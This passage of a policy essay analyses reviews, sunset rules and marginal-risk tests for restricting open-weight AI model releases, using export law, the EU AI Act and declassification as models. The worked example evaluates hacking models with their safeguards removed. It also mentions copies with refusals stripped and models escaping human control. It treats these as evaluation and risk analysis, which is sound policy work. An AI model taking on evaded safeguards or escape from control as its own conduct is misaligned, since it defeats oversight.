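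The rule also required a licence to send controlled weights to a single customer in many countries, but not to publish them worldwide. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an online essay, argues that such exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This goes too far, because the rule would still have bound companies that wanted to keep their weights private, and those companies had the most capable models. But it could not have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

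The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it by 15 May. Two or three days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and had begun to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finishes rescinding it. GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

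BIS had come closer to formal rescission that winter. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. That rule was to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to the government's regulatory agenda. By 5 June, BIS had not issued a replacement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The AGORA database of AI laws lists the Diffusion Rule as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), which is accurate in practice. The open-model test has never been used, so nobody knows how companies or officials would have applied it.

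### Foreign availability

US export regulations have a much older procedure for the same problem with machines and materials. Under Part 768, a company can argue that a control is pointless because the buyer can get an equivalent from somebody else. The Secretary of Commerce may find "foreign availability" only if the alternative meets four tests:

- It is available in fact, meaning that the country concerned makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
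- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- It is of comparable quality. It must have the characteristics that the control list specifies, and be alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.
- It is available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For a country that the controls are aimed at, this means enough to meet its military needs.

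A company, an advisory committee of industry and government experts, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can start the foreign availability procedure in Part 768 of the export regulations. The 1979 statute behind it sensibly required officials to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them, unless reliable evidence contradicted them. In 2015 the department used the procedure to find that China could already obtain plasma etching machines, which chipmakers use to cut circuits, comparable to American ones. Congress replaced the statute in 2018 but told the department to keep a process for judging whether foreign items are comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity, and Part 768 stayed in the regulations.

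Part 768 also lets the President keep a control for national security reasons after a finding of foreign availability, but the President must then negotiate with the supplying countries to end that availability. If the talks fail, the control ends after six months, or after eighteen if the President extends the period. The government therefore can't keep a control indefinitely once it has accepted that the control is ineffective.

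The procedure covers only items controlled for national security. According to AGORA's copy of the Diffusion Rule, the licence requirement for weights was in the regional stability section of the regulations, so Part 768 probably never applied to them. The procedure is still the best legal model for reviewing restricted weights, with some changes.

The quality test needs the fewest changes. It covers attributes relevant to the purpose of the control, so an overall benchmark score would not satisfy it if the purpose was to keep hacking skills from criminals. The quantity test has to work differently for weights because people can copy a file without limit. The scarce resource is the hardware to run it, so a reviewer would ask whether attackers could run enough attempts to do serious harm. Requiring a foreign source makes no sense for open weights, since it would exclude gpt-oss, which an American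 company published and people anywhere can download. Negotiation would not work either, because a government that regretted a release could not retrieve the copies.

### Reassessment and exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It does not forbid their developers to publish weights, so it is useful here mainly as an example of a review on request. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Article 52(5) then lets the provider ask for a reassessment, on these terms:

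- The provider must wait at least six months after the designation.
- The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then.
- The Commission must take the request into account and may decide to reassess the model.
- If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

These provisions have applied since August 2025. They put the whole burden on the provider, and the Commission has no deadline for its answer. Six months is a long wait when Kimi K3.1 Pro could match a closed model's overall score after 64 days. Outside experts can prompt the Commission to designate a model, but only the provider has a right under Article 52(5) to ask for the designation's removal. A hospital or university that would benefit from the removal has to persuade the provider to apply.

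An open equivalent might count as a new reason, but the Act does not specify this. It ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider could argue that newer models had overtaken its own. The criteria for designation include a model's size, training computation, benchmark results and number of users, but not whether an equally dangerous model is available to download.

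Article 52(5) also applies only to models that the Commission has designated by a decision. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that bring systemic risk. When a provider notifies the Commission of such a model, it can argue that the model is an exception.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its sixth safety commitment requires companies to protect models with systemic risk against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights the public can download. A company can apply this exemption itself, without asking for a review.

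"Inferior" is a stricter test than "comparable", because R's developer must keep protecting R's weights until an open model is better than R. This gives some protection against errors in measurement. However, the code refers to capabilities in general, and R could be worse than S overall but better at hacking. The safer reading is that R must be inferior in every capability that makes it dangerous. Otherwise a company could relax its security because an open model was better at writing or mathematics, and a thief could steal a model that is better at hacking than the open one.

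### Proposals for AI models

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues observed that the updated DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored higher on an aggregate benchmark than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might help people make weapons. They acknowledged that the benchmark did not measure that danger. Their point was that there is no common standard, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous.

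Their remedy is a set of release tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They want national AI safety institutes to define the risk thresholds and the tests, because formal international standards take too long. The developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about safety to the evidence for it. For R, the claim might be that publishing the weights would not let criminals break into more systems than they already can with S. The developer who wants to open a model has to make the case for doing so, which suits a decision nobody can reverse. But the tiers include no rule for a developer who is content to keep its model closed.

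The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues for Concordia AI and Z.AI adds reviews to a similar system. A model in the green zone is suitable for full release. A model in the yellow zone may be released in stages or to selected users. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends its release. The developer should retest a model after any material change in its training data, later training, architecture, use of tools or form of release. It should also check periodically whether the general trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

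All of these triggers concern changes that the developer makes. The release of a rival open-weight model would be considered only at the periodic check, for which Tse and colleagues set no interval. They do require the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a release that would exceed the closed frontier, and only simplified tests for one well below it. A developer could add an open-model trigger without changing the rest of the framework.

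For a review, the most useful idea in Tse and colleagues' framework is that a threshold depends on the model's dangerous abilities, who could use them and in what settings, weighed against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous one year can therefore be acceptable the next, because hospitals have repaired their systems or DNA companies have begun to screen orders. A review should look for two separate reasons to loosen a restriction: better defences, which reduce the harm the capability can do, and an open equivalent, which reduces the harm the restriction prevents.

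Thinking Machines bases its release policy on the same two considerations, the model and how ready the world is for it. At each step, it wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it accepts that a model held back today may become safe enough to open later. It also warns that the steps must follow each other quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The company has not said who would judge the evidence or when. Without a date or a trigger, a developer could follow this rule sincerely and never take the next step.

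A stricter condition would let a developer publish a model only once society could withstand the threats it posed. Evaluators would fine-tune the model, give it the best tools its users could have and list the significant new harms it made possible. The developer would then tell the people affected and help them prepare, for instance by improving phishing detection or the screening of DNA orders. Under this condition, a developer could publish a harmless model immediately but could never publish one that enabled an attack with no possible defence.

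This condition resembles the disclosure of software flaws, but has no deadline. Having no deadline protects the public if defenders are late, but it also removes much of the pressure on them to finish. A government might have to fine companies that put off the necessary work. The condition also depends on evaluators foreseeing what people will do with the weights as tools improve.

How the condition treats an open equivalent depends on the word "new". If S already makes the same attacks possible, R adds no new harm and could pass, even though society is not yet robust to either model. If the condition instead required robustness to everything R can do, R would stay closed until the defences were ready, even if S was already open. For hacking, counting only new harm is more reasonable, because it doesn't penalise R's users for a danger that R's developer can no longer prevent.

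Governments may also change how often open equivalents appear. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that China is moving towards its own tiered rules. Developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models could be used only in China. If this slows the release of strong Chinese models, a restriction elsewhere may last longer than past lags suggest. Unlike a date based on those lags, a trigger would adjust automatically.

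### Weights that should stay closed regardless

Some people would exclude the most dangerous models from this kind of review. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports weighing costs and benefits for open weights in general, but argues that it is irresponsible to publish any model that could create weapons of mass destruction. It gives the example of a model whose expert knowledge of viruses could let untrained people engineer a catastrophic weapon.

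Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reach a similar conclusion about frontier models in general. They would have an independent body place each model in one of three tiers according to its abilities, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. Each model would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, and the weights of top-tier models would never be public. The body may provisionally place a model one tier higher until its developer supplies evidence of safety. The scheme does not test models against existing open ones. But Toh and Jain describe the top tier as "at or near the frontier", so a model might leave it as the frontier advances. If the ban on release is meant to be absolute, the top tier would need to be defined by a fixed level of capability.

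For most dangers, the fact that S can already help someone make the same weapon is a strong argument that withholding R achieves nothing. The argument is weaker when a single success could kill millions. Suppose that S creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, and that publishing R would raise it to 1.1 in 1,000. That increase of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. No set of tests could reliably detect so small a difference, so testers could find R and S equivalent even if publishing R would add this risk.

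Keeping these weights closed also sacrifices relatively little. Vaccine researchers can use the model through a monitored service or on the developer's premises, and a review can still widen that access. The rule needs a testable threshold, because a ban on every model with some knowledge of biology would cover most useful models. The release of an open equivalent should not be a reason to publish a model above the threshold. Better defences might eventually be a reason, if they made the weapon much harder to build or use.

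### A review of model R

The restricted hacking model R and the open-weight model S have equal overall scores. The researcher's request has started a review of R's restriction, and an outside institute with access to both models carries it out. R is well below the threshold for weapons of mass destruction, so the review could lead to its publication.

**Match in the relevant domain.** The institute fine-tunes both models and removes their safeguards. It then makes 400 attempts with each model on short exploit tasks and another 400 on long simulated attacks. If the models are equally capable, this is usually enough to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in their success rates.

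The restriction was meant to hold back criminals who cannot train or steal a model, so the institute checks whether they can rent S from a host that does not screen its customers, and whether someone has already uploaded a version of S with its refusals removed.

Publishing R's weights releases everything it can do, so the institute also compares R and S in biology and other dangerous fields. It then compares their ease of use and hardware costs, and has testers use the two models together.

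**Benefits that S has not already brought.** Suppose that purchasing rules bar 2,000 public hospitals from using S. With R, they could prevent 200 successful attacks a year. A monitored service could prevent 80 of these by helping the hospitals repair their software. Preventing the other 120 requires analysing confidential records that must stay on the hospitals' own machines.

The institute looks for the smallest loosening of a restriction that secures the benefits. It compares each step with the one before it, so it does not count benefits that a hosted service would already provide as reasons to publish the weights.

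Two sets of results lead to different decisions. In both, criminals can easily get S, and the institute finds no important difference between S and R outside hacking. Criminals make 1,000 long attacks a year with S and would all switch to R if its weights were public. The hosted service, with its filters on, adds almost no misuse.

| | Review that passes | Review that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short exploit tasks | R 61%, S 59% | R 61%, S 59% |
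| Success on long attacks | R 46%, S 44% | R 46%, S 21% |
| Extra successful attacks a year if R is public | About 20 | About 250 |
| Extra attacks prevented by publishing, beyond the hosted service | 120 | 120 |
| Decision | Publish the weights | Offer a hosted service and keep the weights closed |

In the review that passes, the data are compatible with R being up to about eight points better on long attacks. Even with an eight-point advantage, publication would add about 80 successful attacks a year and prevent 120. The institute also considers giving copies only to the hospitals. But if each of the 2,000 hospitals had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, there would be about 20 leaks a year on average. The weights would soon be public anyway, so publication is the smallest step that delivers the benefit.

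Thinking Machines' rule would lead to the same decision here, but the two approaches can differ. If the hosted service could have prevented all 200 attacks, the smallest sufficient loosening would have been the service, while the most open option supported by the evidence might still have been publication. The argument for publishing the weights in that case is that people find uses for open weights that nobody predicted. That is a good reason to publish the first strong open model in a field, but a weaker reason to publish R, because S is already available for most of those uses.

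In the review that fails, the overall score misled the researcher because S equals R on short tasks, but R completes more than twice as many long attacks. Publishing R would cause about twice as much harm as it would prevent. The hospitals still get the hosted service as a result of the request. The institute publishes its reasons and says it will reopen the question if an open-weight model completes at least 36% of the long attacks, which would put that model within ten points of R. Otherwise, the institute will look again in six months.

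## Sunset rules: restrictions that end unless renewed

A review can loosen the restriction on model R only if somebody carries it out. If the outside institute promises to look again in six months and then loses its funding, R stays in its tier. A sunset rule reverses this default by ending the restriction on a set date unless someone renews it before then. In a scheduled release, by contrast, the developer intends to publish the weights regardless of what happens in the meantime.

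The default matters most when the people who can lift a restriction gain nothing by doing so. R's developer will be blamed if it publishes the weights and a criminal uses them, but if the weights stay closed, a hospital that could have stopped an attack with R will probably never find out. The developer may also earn money by selling access. Under a sunset rule, it can still renew the restriction for these reasons, but the restriction ends if it does nothing.

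A sunset rule can still cause harm if nobody reviews the restrictions before they end. Suppose a developer restricts ten models and its staff are too busy to review any of them. Seven of the restrictions no longer serve a purpose, and three still prevent harm. If the restrictions have no end date, all ten models stay closed, including the seven that could be released. If the weights are published automatically when the restrictions expire, all ten models become public, including the three that should have stayed closed. The developer can release the seven models later, but it cannot withdraw the three once their weights are public.

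### A request form with no end date

In May 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced a language model with 175 billion parameters that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI offered the weights on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence meant to "prevent misuse". Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. The announcement set no end date for these conditions.

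In August 2026, the page still told visitors to request access, but by then the form protected very little. Anyone could download the 66-billion-parameter version from Hugging Face's *OPT* page, and a user had uploaded a converted copy of the full model, *OPT 175B NumPy*. Much stronger models, such as gpt-oss-120b, were also free to download. Meta had archived OPT's code, which it last changed in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Metaseq*. It is unclear whether anyone at Meta still answers requests.

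The form probably does little harm, because few people need a language model from 2022. But a researcher who respects the terms may never get an answer, while a less careful one downloads the copy. A two-year sunset would have forced Meta to decide in 2024 whether to keep the form.

Licence restrictions on published weights can also remain after the reasons for them no longer apply. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's licence for V3 restricted how people could use the model, while its newer R1 model had the permissive MIT licence. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and then back. The developers decided on each change separately, with no schedule that users could have relied on.

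### Declassification after 25 years

The US government has long had a sunset rule for classified records. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) declassifies those of permanent historical value on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

An agency that wants to keep information secret for longer must show that the information belongs to one of nine categories. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026), the agency must also get approval from an interagency panel. It must apply at least a year before the deadline and explain, for each item, what damage early release would do. The criteria become stricter at 50 years and again at 75. The notice lists 32 agencies, military commands and other bodies with exemptions at 25 years, but only seven with exemptions at 75. Information that would identify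 human intelligence sources or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction is exempt from the 50-year deadline.

In practice, declassification has been far from automatic. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005) explained that, before a deadline at the end of 2006, agencies could declassify a record, exempt it, exclude it, delay it or refer it to another agency. Referrals caused much of the trouble, because one record may contain secrets from several agencies and each wants to check its own. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on secrecy, blamed this process for a backlog of about 400 million pages at the National Archives.

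Money alone did not clear the declassification backlog. Agencies spent $1.343 billion on declassification between 1997 and 2007, not counting the intelligence agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond "A Declassification System That Does Not Work"*. Federal News Network later reported that reviewers had examined about 90% of the backlog to some degree, but that the public could see 42 million pages, roughly a tenth of the total. Automatic declassification still required the equivalent of 390 full-time staff in 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

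Records from 2001 reach the 25-year deadline on 31 December 2026. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board stressed that agencies must be ready for the deadline on records about the 11 September attacks. It also complained that 17 interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission were still secret, against the commission's wishes.

A developer has a handful of models to consider, so it should not face a backlog of this kind, but it could still copy the loophole. If asking another body to look at a restriction counts as a reason to miss the deadline, the restriction can continue indefinitely without anyone defending it.

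### Software licences that change on a set date

Some software companies write an end date for restrictions into their licences. MariaDB, a database company, created the Business Source License in 2016. By default, anyone may read and modify the code but must pay to use it in production, meaning for real work. Each release has a "Change Date", when an open-source licence replaces these terms. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) lists sixteen well-known projects that use the licence. Half set the date four years after release, and the others set it between about two and five years after.

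The software company Sentry found that the many variants of this licence confused users. In November 2023 it published the Functional Source License, which has a fixed two-year term and forbids only uses that compete with the developer's services. Sentry's *Now's the Time for Delayed Open Source* says that delayed licensing has worked well for the company. Sentry also helped pay for the study by Schoen and colleagues, which the Open Source Initiative published.

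These licences expire reliably because users already have the code. The company doesn't have to publish anything on the Change Date, so it cannot prolong the restriction by neglect. Schoen and colleagues contrast this with a public pledge, which works only if somebody keeps it. The developer of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, made such a pledge in the 1990s and released each version under an open licence after about a year. Later owners dropped the delay because it had little effect on whether commercial customers paid.

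A licence of this kind would suit weights that people already have, such as those of OPT-175B or DeepSeek V3. It does not work for weights that a developer is withholding, because somebody must still publish them. The developer could give a copy to a third party with instructions to release it on the expiry date unless the restriction is renewed, but the weights could then be stolen from the third party as well as from the developer.

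The companies also choose these periods to protect revenue, so they are no guide to how long dangerous weights should stay closed.

### Laws that expire

Many American states have sunset laws, under which an agency or regulation ends unless the legislature renews it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) explains that reviewers usually examine the agency or regulation before it expires and recommend letting it lapse, changing it or keeping it as it is. The paper also describes the expiry date as a bargaining tool for the legislature. An outside institute with the power to refuse a renewal could use the date in a similar way, for example to make R's developer admit more hospitals to its hosted service.

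The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that a recent round of reviews in Texas led to 100 reforms of state law and 106 instructions to managers, with estimated savings of $135 million over five years. The benefits came from changing how agencies worked. A sunset can therefore be useful even if the legislature renews almost everything, provided it uses the deadline to review carefully what it renews.

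Legislatures do not always review expiring rules properly. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises his 2025 study with Jones, which used state data from 1963 to 2022. Sunsets on whole agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied a good deal between states. Sunsets on regulations helped only if legislators examined each rule and the rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls the study the most rigorous test to date, but Quandt is the institute's research director.

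Congress has often extended temporary powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set several surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress then renewed them more than once, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Congress may keep renewing a power out of habit or because it has carefully judged that the power is still needed, so counting renewals can't show whether a sunset has worked.

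But a sunset can become almost meaningless if officials renew restrictions out of habit. A one-year restriction that they renew 95% of the time, whatever the evidence, will last 20 years on average (1/0.05), compared with two years if they renew it half the time.

Sunsets may also make restrictions more common. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that laws with an expiry date pass more easily. If officials then renew them by habit, the public could end up with more lasting restrictions than if every law had been permanent. The legal scholar Gersen recognises a political "dark side" to temporary laws but thinks they should be the normal choice in some well-defined areas. His case study is legislation on newly recognised risks. Access to model weights seems a good candidate for temporary rules, since officials know little at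 launch about who will misuse a model and may know much more a year later.

### Few sunsets in AI policy

No developer or government appears to have adopted a true sunset for withheld weights. The closest case is an American export control on AI software. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) began requiring a licence to export certain programs for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, except to Canada. The control was to last one year. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that unless officials extended it or moved the software to another category, the software would fall into EAR99, a looser class for items that the main control list does not specify.

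Officials could extend the control because they had proposed it within the first year to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) granted a second extension, bringing the control's total length to three years. Under the procedure in Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), extending it further required a senior official to publish a finding that the extension served national security or foreign policy. Officials renewed the control at the first deadlines, but each renewal was public and the requirements increased over time.

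The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would create a government programme to test advanced AI systems. LegisTrack reports that the programme would end after seven years unless renewed. This sunset would not end restrictions on any particular model. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a time limit for a treaty that caps the computation used to train AI. When the treaty expired, governments would vote on whether to extend it. He likes a date because it is simple and everyone can verify it, but warns that developers expecting the treaty to lapse could prepare to expand as soon as it did. The date would also give lobbyists an obvious occasion to influence the vote. Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation would work out better conditions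 for relaxing the limits. R's developer could likewise set a short first term and use it to write the tests for renewal.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues more broadly that no AI governance document properly states when it goes out of date. It recommends that each document name the events that end its validity, a maximum period after which someone must check it even if none of those events has happened, and the person responsible for the check. A sunset rule for model weights needs all three. If no one is responsible for the check, a developer can miss the sunset date as easily as it can forget a review.

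### Three designs for model weights

Diplomatic cables and troop movements often become less sensitive with age, which is the usual argument for expiry. Whether model weights do depends on what has happened in the meantime. Hospitals may have repaired the flaws that R can find, but better tools may also have made R more capable than it was at launch. The government does not rely on age alone for weapon designs, and exempts them from automatic declassification at 50 years. For the same reason, a model above the threshold for weapons of mass destruction should not have a sunset that ends in publication.

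For other models, the choice of what happens on the sunset date matters more than the length of the sunset period. Suppose R's developer expects an open equivalent after a year and sets a twelve-month sunset. The table shows what happens if open models advance faster or slower than expected.

| What expiry leads to | Open equivalent after 5 months | Open equivalent after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
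| Full openness: the developer publishes the weights | The weights stay closed for 7 months longer than necessary | Unless someone renews, attackers get R's abilities a year early |
| Next looser tier: the developer opens a hosted service with safeguards to the public | The service comes 7 months late, and the weights stay closed until someone decides otherwise | The public gets the service a year early, but the developer can withdraw it |
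| A mandatory public decision: the developer renews or loosens the restriction, with reasons | The decision comes 7 months late but has to address the equivalent | The developer can renew, and outsiders can check its reasons |

None of these designs adjusts in time if open models improve quickly, because the expiry date is fixed. A trigger, such as an open model passing a named test, can bring the decision forward. If open models improve slowly, a restriction that still works may lapse because nobody renews it.

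In the two reviews of R, wrongly keeping the weights closed would have led to about 100 extra successful attacks a year, and wrongly publishing them to about 130. The yearly harms are similar, but the developer can reverse only the decision to keep the weights closed.

Letting restrictions expire into full openness is therefore a poor choice for dangerous weights. It suits cases like OPT-175B, where forgetting the date would at worst let people download an outdated model. It also puts the most pressure on a developer that would otherwise do nothing.

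**Expiry into the next looser tier** applies some of that pressure at much less risk. If the developer forgets the date, approved access becomes a monitored public service, and the developer can tighten access again if misuse rises. The sequence has to stop there, because if every tier expired into the next, a few missed dates would make R's weights public without anyone having decided to release them.

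**Expiry into a mandatory public decision** is better for that last step, but the rule must specify what happens if the developer doesn't publish one. If the weights stay closed, the rule is just an ordinary review with a deadline. Instead, an outside institute could take over the decision, or the developer could lose the right to charge for R until it publishes one. Either consequence would give the developer a reason to decide, without the risk of releasing the weights by accident.

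I think the best arrangement for R combines the last two designs. After six months, a hosted service would replace restricted access. That is close to the time testers in 2026 found open models took to catch up at hacking. The developer would then have to publish a decision about the weights every six months. It could justify the first renewal itself, but later ones would need the outside institute's agreement to make renewal by habit harder, much as secrecy exemptions become harder to obtain with time.

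Someone outside the company also needs the power to enforce the dates. One model is an old agreement over Qt, a software toolkit owned by the company Trolltech. The makers of KDE, a free desktop environment, depended on Qt and feared that Trolltech might abandon it. A KDE foundation therefore obtained the right to release Qt under an open licence if Trolltech substantially stopped developing it for more than a year. Trolltech never gave the foundation cause to use that right. A hospital association could sign a similar contract with R's developer, but with the right to send an overdue decision to the institute rather than to release the weights.

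## How rules drift toward opening everything or closing everything

A rule that works well for one model can have bad results when many developers apply it in turn. If each published model sets the standard for the next, developers may keep loosening restrictions until they publish almost everything. The most capable models may instead all stay closed if old restrictions remain after they are no longer needed and each new model brings new restrictions. Both processes advance easily and rarely reverse.

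### The drift toward openness

The drift toward openness has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability.
2. That model joins the baseline, because anyone can now download it.
3. Other developers calculate that an equal or slightly stronger model would add little risk to this baseline. They publish their own weights or weaken the safeguards on a hosted model.
4. The strongest of the new releases becomes the next baseline.

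Nobody can recall released weights, so the baseline capability against which a marginal-risk test compares new models never falls. Better defences can reduce the harm people do with that capability, but the test doesn't require anyone to build them.

Williams and colleagues call the gradual form of this process a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and a reviewer approves any release that would raise the current total by less than 10%. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the total by 5%. The reviewer approves every release, but the total reaches 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, a rise of 63%. The first model adds five attacks and the tenth nearly eight, because each increase applies to a larger total.

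Stating the limit as a number of attacks, in line with the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, removes that last effect. With a limit of seven extra attacks per release, the eighth model would fail. But a series of models that each added six would pass indefinitely. The total is also hard to see when developers use different, changing baselines, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that it could then grow undetected.

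The releases of gpt-oss, Inkling and Beam, which were each compared with the open models available at the time, look like an early case of this drift, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 raised the baseline for hacking much more. So far, the drift has come more from developers who published stronger models than from those who followed close behind.

The sudden form is a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly do the same to avoid losing customers. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer gives some protection against this. If five companies with equal safeguards all followed it, none could weaken its safeguards first, because none would have a less careful rival to cite. Only a developer not bound by the condition could start the race. Once that developer had published its weights, the five would only have to stay more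 protective than that developer, which would require very little.

A race can begin even before anyone has lowered a safeguard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what would happen if companies took into account the models they expected from competitors. Each company might then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### Krueger's objection to marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks marginal risk should not be an accepted standard at all. He compares an AI developer to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this acceptable. He also points out that only about three to ten companies develop frontier models, so if the total risk is intolerable, a third or a tenth of it probably is too.

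His most practical objection is that developers can pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. If the test allows increases in total risk of up to 10%, a company can't publish a model that raises it by 20%, but it can publish two that each raise it by 9.5%. Ten companies that each add 1% a month would also pass, although together they raise the total by more than 10% a month. And if everybody reasons this way, they have less incentive to agree on a shared limit.

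The laboratory example is weaker than it seems. The second laboratory adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly chance of a pandemic, regardless of the first, so a correct marginal calculation would give grounds to reject it too. Each additional model likewise adds almost its full risk of causing an accident or escaping human control. It may add less to the risk of misuse, because a criminal who already has one suitable model may gain little from another.

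Krueger accepts that this overlap also undermines the calculation about three to ten companies. Suppose three open models can each help the same criminals carry out the same attack. Removing any one of them would not prevent the attack, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, yet together they have created the whole danger. This strengthens the case for joint limits, because the developers could have prevented the harm only by acting together.

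The industry replies that a fixed historical standard has problems too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a company may be unable to keep to one on its own without industry-wide standards. The Forum accepts that moving baselines can produce "risk creep" but does not offer a solution.

Krueger's objection shows that marginal risk should not be the only test. Marginal risk measures what a developer's own choice would change, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish model R. But a government deciding whether the industry is acting acceptably needs to know the total risk.

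### The drift toward closure

Besides fear of blame, a developer has a financial reason to keep a restriction that no longer prevents harm. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes closed access as the business model that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia led the letter, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

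Some people accused Anthropic of protecting its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It is hard to infer anyone's motives from the letter, because signing it did not oblige OpenAI or Google to publish anything, and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models.

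Safety and commercial interest can be hard to separate even within one product. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers). When a filter flagged a request, an older model answered it. Anthropic told users about the switch in every case except distillation. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made that filter visible too. Preventing distillation can stop dangerous skills from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

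Each new frontier model also gives its developer a new reason to restrict access. Suppose a developer launches a stronger model every four months and lifts each restriction after five months, when an open equivalent appears. Its best model is then always restricted, even though no restriction lasts long. That may be justified if every new model is more dangerous than the last. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less well-meaning companies will use it as a precedent.

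Limits on open developers can make the gap between open and closed models permanent. If developers may release a model's weights only when another open model already matches it, and all of them obey, the best open models stop improving. If one developer ignores the limit, its model becomes the new baseline, and the others may release models that match it. The same rule can therefore lead to opening everything or closing everything, depending on whether the least cautious developer complies.

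By late 2026, rules had not drifted all the way to opening everything or closing everything. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it, and that a major American developer had returned to publishing weights. China's direction is also unsettled. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July for more open source, but in the same speech asked for AI to remain secure and controllable.

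### Brooks and the danger of concentrated power

In August 2025, Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers that companies were settling on an unspoken rule of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping the best ones closed. He cited gpt-oss and Meta, which had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models to itself.

Brooks thinks a general-purpose technology should be restricted only on confident evidence of serious harm, and that the evidence about frontier models was too speculative. He also thinks the developer need not be the main safeguard, because banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can check their customers. Legal duties that assume developers control how a model is used fall hardest on open developers, who give up that control when they publish.

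Brooks argues that keeping open models behind would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few companies. People would lose the privacy that open weights give and the freedom to inspect and adapt a model. He notes that developers had already shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. He would allow publication by default and, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision.

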